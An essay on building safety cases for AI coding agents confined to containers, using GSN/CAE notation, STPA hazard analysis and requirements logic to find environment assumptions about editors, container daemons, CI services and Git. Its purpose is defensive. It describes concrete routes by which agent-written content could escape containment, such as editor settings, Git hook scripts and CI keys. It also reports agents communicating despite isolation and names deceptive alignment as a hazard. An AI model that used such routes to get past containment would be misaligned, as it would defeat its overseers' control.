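# Safety cases for AI agents whose containment depends on unvetted software

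## Safety cases for contained agents and the software around them

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system will be acceptably safe when people use it for a given purpose in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems also use safety cases, as do the people responsible for high-rise buildings. AI developers adopted the method recently. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

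An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and edit files as well as produce text. Developers often run an agent inside a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's processes can read, write and reach. The safety case may then rest on a containment claim that the agent can cause only permitted kinds of effects, whatever it tries. The sandbox alone is rarely enough to establish this claim. Programs outside the sandbox open the agent's files, manage its container and build its code, and often nobody has examined those programs for the property the safety case needs from them. A program that has not been examined for that property is unvetted in the sense used here, even if it is an excellent editor with millions of users.

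### Claims, argument and evidence

Definitions of the safety case differ in whether they put evidence or argument first. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, once defined it as a documented body of evidence that provides a convincing argument. The UK Ministry of Defence, in a 2007 standard quoted by Feakins and colleagues, defined it as a structured argument supported by a body of evidence. The Ministry's order is the better guide, because a project can have a great deal of evidence and still have no safety case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), calls this problem "evidence without argument". The certifying authority receives many safety reports but no coherent account of what they are meant to demonstrate.

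A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete", an example from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test log or a reliability report, and is not itself true or false. SCSC requires a claim to be a full sentence and a reference to evidence to be a noun phrase. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

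Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, regards the explicit argument as the chief novelty of assurance cases, the general form of which safety cases are one kind. He compares them with DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for them. A developer who meets all 71 has plenty of evidence, and trusts the committee that wrote the list to have asked for enough. A long record supports that trust for familiar kinds of aircraft, but the record may not apply to a new kind of system, so somebody has to write down why the evidence is sufficient.

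Most steps in a safety case are what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons to believe a claim but do not prove it.

### Two notations and a four-line example

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, and two notations are widely used. One of them, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite a figure that about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes GSN's six elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and solutions point to evidence. Contexts fix how to read a goal or strategy, justifications explain why a step is acceptable, and assumptions record what has to hold for the step to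 work.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation developed by Adelard, is named after its main elements. Rushby finds it similar to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The two use different shapes, and their arrows run in opposite directions. CAE also puts more emphasis on the written justification of each step, while GSN puts more on the overall structure.

A very small case for a contained agent could have four lines:

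| In GSN | In CAE | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | The agent cannot change any file outside the project folder. |
| Strategy | Argument | Consider every path through which a process in the container can write. |
| Solution | Evidence | Report of write attempts from inside the container |
| Assumption | Assumption, or side-claim if it has support | No program outside the container changes files at the agent's direction. |

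The goal can be false even when the first three lines are all in order. Testers can try every path from inside the container and see the system block each write outside the folder. Their report is good evidence about processes in the container, but it doesn't cover a program elsewhere that opens the folder and acts on its contents. Only the fourth line covers that program. This line is an environment assumption, a condition on the surrounding software that must hold for the containment claim to be true, and no evidence supports it.

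### Why the place of an assumption matters

The fourth line has no evidence under it, which the rules allow. SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". GSN has one kind of link for support and another for context. Support links can join a goal to other goals, to a strategy or to evidence. An assumption can attach only by a context link, so an author who follows the notation cannot put evidence under it.

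An assumption attached to a goal or strategy also applies to the whole argument below it, without being restated. (A justification applies only to the element that carries it.) Every branch of a large case can therefore depend on an assumption near the top that appears only once, in an oval at the side of the diagram.

Yan and colleagues give a worked example, adapted from an earlier one, of a safety argument that depends heavily on a single assumption. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Below it, a branch for each known hazard shows how the design deals with that hazard. The argument assumes that "All hazards have been identified". If the engineers missed one, the top goal can be false even when every branch is sound, and checking the branches will not expose the mistake.

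Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses a hollow diamond under a goal to show that the author has not developed the argument for it. Reviewers will read this as unfinished work, whereas they can easily take an assumption, which has a different symbol, as settled. For a claim about unvetted software, the diamond is often more candid than an assumption, at least until somebody decides that no supporting argument will be provided.

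In CAE, the same statement can be either an assumption or a side-claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats a claim asserted without justification as an assumption, much as GSN does. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), an assumption that needs explicit justification becomes a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, summarise a stricter form of CAE. When an author splits a claim into parts, the side-claim typically states that the parts cover the whole. For a contained agent, it might state that file writes, network traffic and requests to the container's manager are the only channels. Even in this stricter form, a finished case may still end in assumptions, alongside evidence and residual risks (doubts that the assessors could not refute and chose to accept).

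Rushby questions whether assumptions deserve separate treatment. In his scheme, a claim holds only if everything beneath it is true, so a false assumption is as damaging as a false subclaim. His example is an aircraft component that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. That argument assumes that no other modes exist, and someone has to consider how to establish this. Assumptions look special because neighbouring statements may be meaningless without them, as "x divided by y exceeds 3" is meaningless when y is zero. He suggests reading the subclaims in order, so that each assumes only those before it, which prevents circular reasoning. He also wants authors to state assumptions where they define a subclaim and check them wherever they use it, which is one purpose of a written assumption record. In 2015 he found no tool support for such checks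 in GSN.

### Containment and the trusted computing base

A container is a common form of sandbox. Its processes share the operating system's kernel with everything else on the machine, but they can access only the files, processes and network connections that the container's configuration allows. When a process tries to write a file, the kernel checks the request against that configuration and allows or refuses it.

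In security engineering, the trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for a security property to hold. "Trusted" means only that the property depends on the component, whether or not anyone has found the component trustworthy.

The trusted computing base depends on the claim. If the claim is that no process in the container can write outside the project folder, the base includes the processor, the kernel, the program that set up the container and the settings it applied. The containment claim is broader because it also covers effects that pass through other programs. Any program that reads what the agent writes, or acts on its requests, may therefore be part of the base. The write tests in the four-line example support only the narrower claim, which is not enough for the safety case.

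Most coding work involves three kinds of surrounding software. A modern editor displays and changes files, but it also checks a project for errors, applies settings stored with the project and starts helper programs, normally with all the user's permissions. A container daemon is a background service that creates, starts and stops containers and controls which of the machine's folders appear inside them. It often runs with administrator privileges, and it carries out requests from programs that can reach its interface. A continuous integration (CI) service fetches code when someone pushes a change to a shared repository, then builds it and runs its tests. Because testing code involves running it, a CI service is designed to execute the code it receives, sometimes with access to passwords or keys.

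The phrase "whatever it tries" also makes the containment claim resemble a security claim. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to join them. The difference matters here because an editor's good reliability record comes from ordinary projects, and an agent searching for a gap does not use the editor the way those projects do.

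### An example deployment

For example, a developer might run a coding agent in a container on a workstation. The agent may write to one project folder, which the workstation shares with the container. The developer opens the same folder in an editor. A daemon on the workstation manages the container. When the work looks finished, the developer pushes it to a shared repository, and a CI service on separate servers builds and tests it.

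The safety case for this deployment has to support the containment claim that, whatever the agent tries, the only effects it can cause are changes to files in the project folder, the display of those files in the editor, and builds and tests on the CI service's temporary machines.

| Program | Reads | Writes | Has permission to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, in the container | The project folder; the container's own files | The project folder; temporary files in the container | Run commands in the container; contact the model that drives it |
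| Editor, on the workstation | The project folder; any file open to the developer's account | The project folder; any file the developer's account can change | Start helper programs with the developer's permissions |
| Container daemon, on the workstation | Requests from programs on the workstation; container settings | Container files and logs; potentially any file on the workstation | Create and stop containers; choose which folders they see; act as administrator |
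| CI service, on separate servers | Pushed code and its build instructions; stored keys | Build outputs, test results and logs | Run the pushed code on temporary machines; use the stored keys |

The agent has the fewest permissions of the four. The editor reads what the agent writes directly, the CI service reads it after a push, and both have permissions the agent lacks. The daemon doesn't need to read the project's contents, but it belongs in the analysis because it sets the container's boundary, and because the containment claim fails if the agent finds any way to send it harmful requests, even through another program. The last column lists each program's powers. For most software, nobody has documented how much of that power the program will use in response to a file's contents.

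In July 2026, security researchers reported that in most of their cases the sandbox had worked, but trusted software outside it had acted on what a coding agent had written (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*). Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws, while Google rated the two findings in its Antigravity tool as hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated.

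The July researchers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. But the results are directly relevant to the four-line case, because where the sandbox held, the case's write tests would have found no problems, and the assumption in its last line could still have been false.

### What safety engineers object to in AI safety cases

AI developers took the name and basic idea of the safety case from engineering, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they left out much of the method. The AI literature recommends safety cases because fields such as nuclear power and aviation use them, but that history supports adopting them for AI only if the AI versions keep the techniques that engineers in those fields rely on.

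Their main complaint is that much of the AI work justifies a release after development is over, by arguing that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong. They point out that aerospace engineers base their confidence on design decisions made throughout development, with tests such as simulated bird strikes as only one step. The same contrast applies to containment. One team might build a sandbox, try to break out of it and report that it could not. Another might decide what an editor or a CI service may do with an agent's files before choosing either, and only this team has had a chance to remove problems with little rework.

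They also fault the construction of some arguments. In one published template, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between the two. The criticism is fair for a claim like this, since "no risk" is hardly straightforward, but it is too strict as a point about notation. Adelard treats the argument node as optional where the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well, and SCSC allows evidence to support a goal directly.

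The treatment of hazards is uneven too. An influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, where developers give a system the wrong objective, counts as a hazard only once the losses pass that threshold, and who decides. Such a threshold may help a developer choose which models to scrutinise hardest, but it is a poor rule for deciding which hazards to record, because an editor that mishandles an agent's files does so in the same way whether the machine holds a hobby project or hospital records.

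Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that cover a single stage of development, such as pretraining, because decisions at different stages affect one another. Their objection can't apply to all component arguments, since they describe conventional safety cases as analyzing both systems and components, but it is dangerous to make separate arguments without combining them.

Some AI researchers distrust safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in 2025 that they have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues recognise this as an old complaint in their own field about "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already wanted to conclude. They propose gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so that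 the safety case has evidence to report. This helps, but the same people still choose what to gather. A more direct check is for a reviewer to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence.

The proposed risk assessment continues throughout a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and the safety case is built on its results. It starts with hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the risk of each, which combines the probability and severity of the harm. Engineers eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A hazard log records the hazards,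 and a tracking system can assign the work on each.

They sketch a hypothetical example involving a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of that knowledge comes from training data, and there is too much data to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk of harmful answers remains. The feedback training can also make the model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner may decide to accept that.

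The top goal in their GSN example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: weapons capabilities of the kind just described, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each event has goals for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from existing research papers, so the example shows how to structure a safety case but does not establish that any particular system is safe. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks the settled standards that other industries use to set safety requirements. They also note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make severity infinite, and they use the "reasonably practicable" test to address this. The test helps less than they suggest, because no effort is disproportionate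 to an infinite loss.

Both of their hazardous events arise in the model. A hazard log for the example deployment would also need events that arise in the surrounding software: the editor runs something the agent wrote, with the developer's permissions; the daemon gives a container access to a folder outside the project; the CI service exposes its keys to a build. None of these requires a deceptive model. An agent could cause the first through an honest mistake in a file, and testing the model alone would not reveal this hazard.

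## Finding the assumptions by analysing the whole system

Reviewing the editor, the container daemon and the CI service separately for environment assumptions will find bugs, but it will tend to miss hazards that arise when every program works as intended. Someone reviewing only the editor has no reason to object when it applies the settings stored in a project, because users want that feature. The feature becomes hazardous when an agent with fewer permissions than the editor can write those settings, and the reviewer can't learn that such an agent exists without looking beyond the editor.

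*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents and disruptions in which no part failed. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. On the Mars Polar Lander, sensors on the landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software therefore treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, and the lander was lost.

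They argue that engineers can analyse parts separately and add up the results only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops or other indirect routes. The example deployment meets none of these conditions. What the editor does depends on files that the agent writes. The developer may also pass the CI service's test results back to the agent, which then changes the code that the service will test next, creating a feedback loop.

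### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that starts from the whole system. Its premise is that accidents happen when nothing enforces the necessary limits on a system's behaviour, whether or not a part has broken. An analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen.

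A loss is any outcome the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, damage or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. A chemical plant that releases toxic material is in a hazardous state even if the wind happens to carry the material away from the nearest town.

This definition is narrower than "potential source of harm", which Feakins and colleagues use. An STPA hazard describes the whole system without naming a component, so "the editor runs something the agent wrote" is too specific for the first step, although it will return in the third. An analyst who starts with the editor can easily overlook other programs that could produce the same state.

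The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. In the example, the developer cannot rewrite the editor but can choose it, configure it and decide what it opens, so it belongs inside the boundary, as do the daemon and the CI service. Other people's computers lie outside, even though someone with a stolen key could do damage there.

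The developer might list three losses: damage to files outside the project, disclosure of private files or keys, and harm to other people's systems. Three hazards could lead to these losses. In each, "agent-written content" means files the agent wrote or changed, and anything built from those files.

- **Stray execution:** agent-written content runs somewhere other than the agent's container or the CI service's temporary machines.
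- **File exposure:** agent-written content can read or change files on the workstation outside the project folder.
- **Key exposure:** agent-written content can read or use stored keys.

Inverting a hazard gives a system-level constraint, for example that agent-written content must run only in the container or on the temporary machines. A constraint can also state what has to happen if prevention fails, such as detecting a program that is running elsewhere and cutting off its access. The handbook advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers have trouble seeing what is missing from a long list.

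### The control structure

A control structure is a model of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. A controller issues control actions (commands or decisions) to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, and problems often start when that picture is wrong. A person's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be no more than a stored setting.

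In the example, the developer is at the top and gives the agent tasks, chooses the editor's settings and opens the folder in it, tells the daemon which container to create, and pushes code for the CI service to build. At the next level, the editor directs its helper programs, the daemon directs the container in which the agent works, and the CI service directs its temporary machines. The agent edits project files and runs commands in its container. Feedback travels upwards as the agent's reports, the editor's display of files and errors, the daemon's logs and the CI service's test results.

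This hierarchy gives the agent no authority over the editor, the daemon or the CI service. Control in STPA means purposeful direction, which is different from being able to provoke a response. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but does not control it. The agent can influence the surrounding software in a similar way, and a diagram that showed only commands and feedback would leave most of that influence out. STPA allows another kind of arrow for inputs and outputs that are neither. For a contained agent, those arrows need the most care:

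- The editor displays the project's files and also reads any settings among them.
- Helper programs that the editor starts read the same files to check or format the code.
- The folder may contain a description of the container that the project needs, and a program with access to the daemon may turn this into a request.
- After a push, the CI service takes both the code and the build instructions from the agent's files.
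- The developer reads the agent's reports, and the results of tests that the agent may have written, before deciding what to approve.

The path through the developer is easy to forget because the developer is a person rather than a program. STPA treats people as controllers like any other, and here the developer's approval affects all three programs.

Leveson and Thomas say that labelling an arrow wrongly does little harm, because an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback will find the same problem when examining feedback. Leaving an arrow out is more serious, since the later steps cover only what is in the model.

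### Unsafe control actions and the resulting assumptions

An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. This can happen in four ways. The controller may fail to provide a necessary action, provide one that is hazardous in that context, or act too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a continuous action too soon or apply it for too long.

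The context matters because almost every action here is safe in some circumstances. For example, a CI service must supply keys to some builds in order to publish anything. The context must describe the actual conditions, not the controller's model of them, because the next step covers mistaken process models. The analyst includes an action even if a safeguard against it already exists. If the editor already asks whether the user trusts a folder, the analyst still lists what would happen if the editor started a program without approval.

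The table lists eight unsafe control actions for the example, with at least one of each type. The last column inverts each action into a condition that the containment claim depends on.

| Program | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Environment assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Starts a program named in the project's settings when the agent has changed those settings since the developer approved them | Stray execution | The editor starts programs from project settings only if the developer has approved the current version of those settings. |
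| Editor | Starts helper programs on a newly opened folder before the developer has decided whether to trust it | Stray execution | The editor runs nothing from a new folder until the developer has decided. |
| Editor | Changes a file elsewhere on the workstation while carrying out an edit inside the project | File exposure | An edit inside the project changes no file outside it, apart from the editor's own records. |
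| Daemon | Gives a container access to another folder when agent-written content prompted the request | File exposure | The daemon gives containers access only to folders that the developer has listed. |
| Daemon | Does not refuse a request that comes from the agent's container | Stray execution, file exposure | The daemon accepts no requests from the agent's container. |
| Daemon | Keeps the agent's container running after the developer has begun to review the folder | Stray execution | The daemon stops every process in the container before the review begins. |
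| CI service | Supplies stored keys to a build that runs agent-written content | Key exposure | The CI service supplies no stored keys to such a build. |
| CI service | Does not erase a temporary machine before using it for another build | Stray execution | The CI service uses each temporary machine for one build and then erases it. |

Leveson and Thomas call an inverted unsafe control action a controller constraint, and expect engineers to build it into the controller. The developer in the example cannot build the constraint into another company's editor, so it becomes an environment assumption. The developer can sometimes enforce this assumption through a setting, but must otherwise depend on the vendor to satisfy it.

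The single assumption in the four-line safety case covers only changes to files, so a CI service could disclose a key without violating it. The eight assumptions are more specific, and a developer could ask about each one separately. All eight unsafe control actions could also occur in programs without bugs, depending on what their designers intended.

### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could happen, or how a safe action could go wrong when the system carries it out. Causes of an unsafe action include a broken controller, a poor decision rule, an unsafe instruction from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes such as "delayed feedback", because the analyst may then miss how several causes combine.

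In one scenario for the editor, the developer inspects a folder and approves it, and the editor stores the approval under the folder's name. The agent later changes the project's settings. When the developer next opens the folder, the editor finds the stored approval and starts the program named in the new settings. The approval was correct when the developer gave it, but the editor's process model is now out of date because nothing informs the editor that the contents have changed. The first assumption in the table therefore refers to the current version of the settings.

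The CI service can fail for a related reason. Suppose it supplies keys when project members submit code and withholds them when strangers do. If the developer pushes the agent's work from the developer's own account, the service follows its rule correctly and supplies the keys, because it has no information about who wrote the code. The daemon may have the same problem. The editor has permission to make requests, and nothing in a request shows that an agent-written file caused it.

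The service and the daemon both grant access based on who makes the request, but the agent's content reaches them under the developer's name. A reviewer who examined either program alone could approve its access rule. This scenario also casts doubt on two assumptions in the table. A CI service cannot withhold keys from agent-written content it cannot recognise, so the developer would have to identify that content for the service or withhold the keys from every build.

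The daemon is also an example of how a safe action can go wrong in execution. The developer tells it to stop the agent's container and begins the review. One process takes a few seconds to finish and writes to a file that the developer has already read. The command is correct and the daemon carries it out, but the developer approves a version of the file that no longer exists.

### Adding an adversary

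The ferry and the lander involved no opponent. A containment claim has to hold whatever the agent tries, so the analysis must also cover deliberate attempts to cause a hazardous state. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed a security variant of the method, now known as STPA-Sec. It focuses more on the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable than on the threat that immediately causes a loss. *SAMD* (2026), on medical devices that use machine learning, describes the variant as adding adversarial thinking to the analysis.

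The handbook's procedure shows that the two descriptions are compatible. The first three steps stay the same. In the fourth, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could forge, alter, block or read each decision rule, command and piece of feedback. For the example deployment, the natural places to start are the paths from the agent's output to other programs' inputs. For instance, the agent can write the project's settings, so the analyst must assume that it will write whichever settings are worst for the developer.

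Rarity is also less reassuring when the agent may be an adversary. The delayed process in the last scenario would seldom write to the wrong file by accident, but an agent looking for a gap could arrange it. STPA suits this problem because it is a worst-case method, in which analysts list what could happen without first estimating how likely it is. The resulting list is long and has no probabilities, but it links each action to its hazards and losses, so the developer can still deal with the worst consequences first.

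### Applications to AI

Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI systems, with varying amounts of checking. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied all four steps to a published sketch of a safety case for an agent working inside an AI company. Mylius found technical, human and organisational causes of harm, and concludes that an unstructured analysis might have missed some of them. That is plausible, but no second team analysed the sketch with another method for comparison. The sketch was also not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was an easy test for STPA. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

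The study also explains how to turn the results into a safety case in Claims-Arguments-Evidence form. The top claim, that the system is safe to deploy in a given context, rests on claims that each loss is prevented. Those rest on claims about hazards, then unsafe control actions, then loss scenarios, with evidence of the safeguards at the bottom. If a vendor changes the editor, the developer can follow these links to find which parts of the argument to revise.

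Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent that an AI company uses internally, which is closer to the example deployment. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and applied STPA and two related methods. One of the unsafe control actions they identified is ordering the agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. The delay might come from the company's approval procedure or from a warning that sat in a queue, so the harm could occur even when every part is working. They had no operational data to confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice.

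Their model has three controllers that act on the company's code: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. They kept the model this abstract because separate parts for sandboxing, code review and CI would have made it too dense for an exploratory study. That was reasonable for questions about company oversight, but analysing a model that omits the editor cannot reveal assumptions about the editor. A containment case therefore needs more detail at the points where programs exchange files.

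In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the method to derive rules for an agent's tools. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books a medical appointment that conflicts with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but tells colleagues why. From what each stakeholder values, the researchers derived two requirements: emails must not reveal private information without authorisation, and the other attendees must be notified promptly of every change to an event. They then turned these into precise rules about where data may flow and in what order the agent may call its tools.

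The researchers checked the rules in Alloy, a language and tool for exploring small formal models. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent. With the rules in place, it found no violations among the sequences it explored, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. Alloy explores sequences only up to a set length. The researchers also had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules depend on accurate labels for what each tool does and which data are private. If a tool's supplier provides those labels, their accuracy is an environment assumption.

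*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. It treats the tool as a system with its own hazards, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist or keeping no record of which model produced a result. From this analysis, the paper derives 8 principles for governing the tool, such as logging every call to a model. It also gives 21 principles for the analyses the tool writes.

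They then had language models analyse the tool's design and counted how many principles appeared in the results. Two strong models together produced 18 of the 21 and all 8 governance principles, while a weaker pair produced 12 and 3. The strong pair also produced all 8 when it analysed a separate tool for reviewing code. These results are less impressive because the models had the principles in their instructions. However, the weaker pair produced none of the 8 governance principles when it analysed three hardware systems under the same instructions, so the models were not simply repeating the principles regardless of subject.

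A separate test used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. Adding the 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. In earlier work, stronger sets of principles had seemed to produce fuller coverage, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when they repeated the work under fixed settings. The study shows that instructions can improve a model's output by the researchers' own standard, but it does not show that the output matches expert work, because no human safety engineers scored the analyses.

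### Whether the list can be complete

STPA gives an analyst a long list of unsafe control actions but no proof that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that they cover every way a listed control action can be unsafe. The types do not help with an action, a program or a path that nobody included in the analysis. For example, the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type, so a model cannot skip one, but it creates no entries for a controller that the model failed to name.

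The problem is the same as in Yan and colleagues' example, where the whole argument depends on the assumption that engineers have identified all hazards. According to the handbook, comparisons with older methods showed that STPA found every cause they found and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a past accident that the analysts had not been told about. This evidence comes from the method's own developers. It is good evidence that STPA finds things other methods miss, but it cannot show that STPA finds everything.

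The most common remedy is to employ several analysts. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same documents, and research on related methods supports them. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton report on 30 expert analysts who used three methods, one of them the counterpart of STPA for investigating accidents. Agreement between analysts was only weak to moderate, although the STPA counterpart produced significantly more consistent results than the other two methods. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared people's results from another systems-based method with an expert analysis. Individuals' results matched the expert analysis poorly, but pooling them significantly improved the match.

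Pooling works only if the analysts miss different things. When Tetteh and colleagues combined four language models, the group covered 17 of the 21 principles and all 8 governance principles, the same as the best model alone. The models listed between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions, so a developer who used only one of the terser models would have had a much shorter list. For the example deployment, three people who know editors, container daemons and CI services respectively would be better than three who know only the agent. They should also draw their control structures separately before comparing them, because analysts who work from the same diagram will miss whatever it omits.

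Incident records provide a check that does not depend on the analysts' imagination. For each relevant incident, the developer asks whether the list already contains the action that caused it. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if corrected earlier. The sandbox findings of July 2026 fit the stray execution hazard, but they are a poor test of the table above because they were public before anyone wrote it. A fairer test would use incidents reported after the developer had finalised the list.

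Even an older incident can reveal a path missing from the control structure. The agents at OpenAI that METR investigated had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. The example has only one agent, so its control structure contains no path between agents. If the developer later ran two agents on the same folder, each could read what the other wrote, and none of the eight assumptions would cover the consequences. But incident records cannot reveal a kind of failure that has never happened or that nobody has reported.

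A developer can also make the list shorter by restricting the interface. An editor that reads settings, starts programs and accepts extensions can respond to a file in more ways than anyone is likely to list, while a viewer that only displays text can respond in far fewer. Doshi and colleagues study agents with a single task because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for general-purpose ones. A coding agent is much closer to general-purpose, but its developer can still restrict what it passes to other programs.

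This is the most useful of the three remedies because it changes what the safety case has to establish. The developer argues that the agent's output can leave the container only through a few named channels, each of which accepts only certain operations, and no longer has to argue that a team thought of everything an editor might do with a file. The claim about channels can also be false, for instance if someone overlooks a shared folder, but a reviewer can test it by inspecting the container's settings and looking for another way out.

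## Writing an assumption that can be checked

The eight environment assumptions for the example deployment came from inverting unsafe control actions, so they describe what the developer needs from the programs, not necessarily what the programs do. "The daemon accepts no requests from the agent's container" is worded as a fact, but someone still has to check whether it is true. "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, makes this distinction precise and shows how much an assumption has to contain.

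### The entailment behind a containment claim

Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which the developer will build, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. In their definitions, collected in the University of Waterloo's glossary *Terminology*, a requirement describes the environment as the customer would like the machine to make it. A statement of domain knowledge describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification describes what the machine should do. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) adds that a programmer should be able to build the machine from the specification without knowing anything more about the environment.

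Write R for the requirement, S for the specification and W (for "world") for the domain knowledge. The project then has to show that

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, says the framework makes it possible to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete. The derivation alone is not enough. If W is false, R can fail even though the logic is perfect, and if the statements in W contradict one another, R follows from them but so does its opposite.

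For a contained agent, R is the containment claim, S is what the developer can configure in the container, and W describes the surrounding software. One part of the claim is enough to show how this works:

- **R:** On the workstation, agent-written content runs only in the agent's container.
- **S:** The agent's processes can write only to the project folder and to the container's temporary files.
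- **W1:** Outside the container, only the editor and its helper programs open files in the project folder, and nothing opens the temporary files.
- **W2:** The editor and its helper programs run no code from the project folder and no command that a file there specifies.

Everything the agent writes is in either the temporary files or the folder (S). Nothing outside the container opens the temporary files, and only the editor and its helpers open the folder (W1). The editor and its helpers run nothing they find in the folder (W2), so R follows.

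W1 is false in the example because the developer has to push the finished work, usually with the version control program Git, which also opens the folder. Git normally keeps its settings in a subfolder of the project, along with hook scripts that it runs automatically at moments such as a push. An agent that can write to this subfolder can make Git run a script of its choosing with the developer's permissions. None of the eight assumptions mentions Git, because nobody drew it in the control structure. The developer can repair the argument by keeping Git's subfolder somewhere the agent cannot write, and by adding Git to W1 and W2.

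A usable assumption describes a program's behaviour in enough detail for R to follow from it and for somebody to catch the program violating it. "The editor is trusted" could not replace W2. In the sense used for a trusted computing base, it means only that the claim depends on the editor. If it means that the editor works as its makers intended, it can be true while R is false, because many editors run commands from project settings on purpose. It is also hard to imagine an observation that would show it to be wrong.

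### What goes in the record

A sentence like W2 still leaves out which editor it describes, how anyone knows, and what to do if it turns out to be false. An assumption record keeps that information in one place. It needs nine fields:

- **Program:** its name, version and configuration.
- **Property:** what the safety case needs the program to do or not do, stated as a fact about its behaviour.
- **Agent behaviour:** what the agent might do to make the property fail. Without this field, a test on ordinary projects would seem to be enough.
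- **Dependent claims:** every claim that fails if the property fails.
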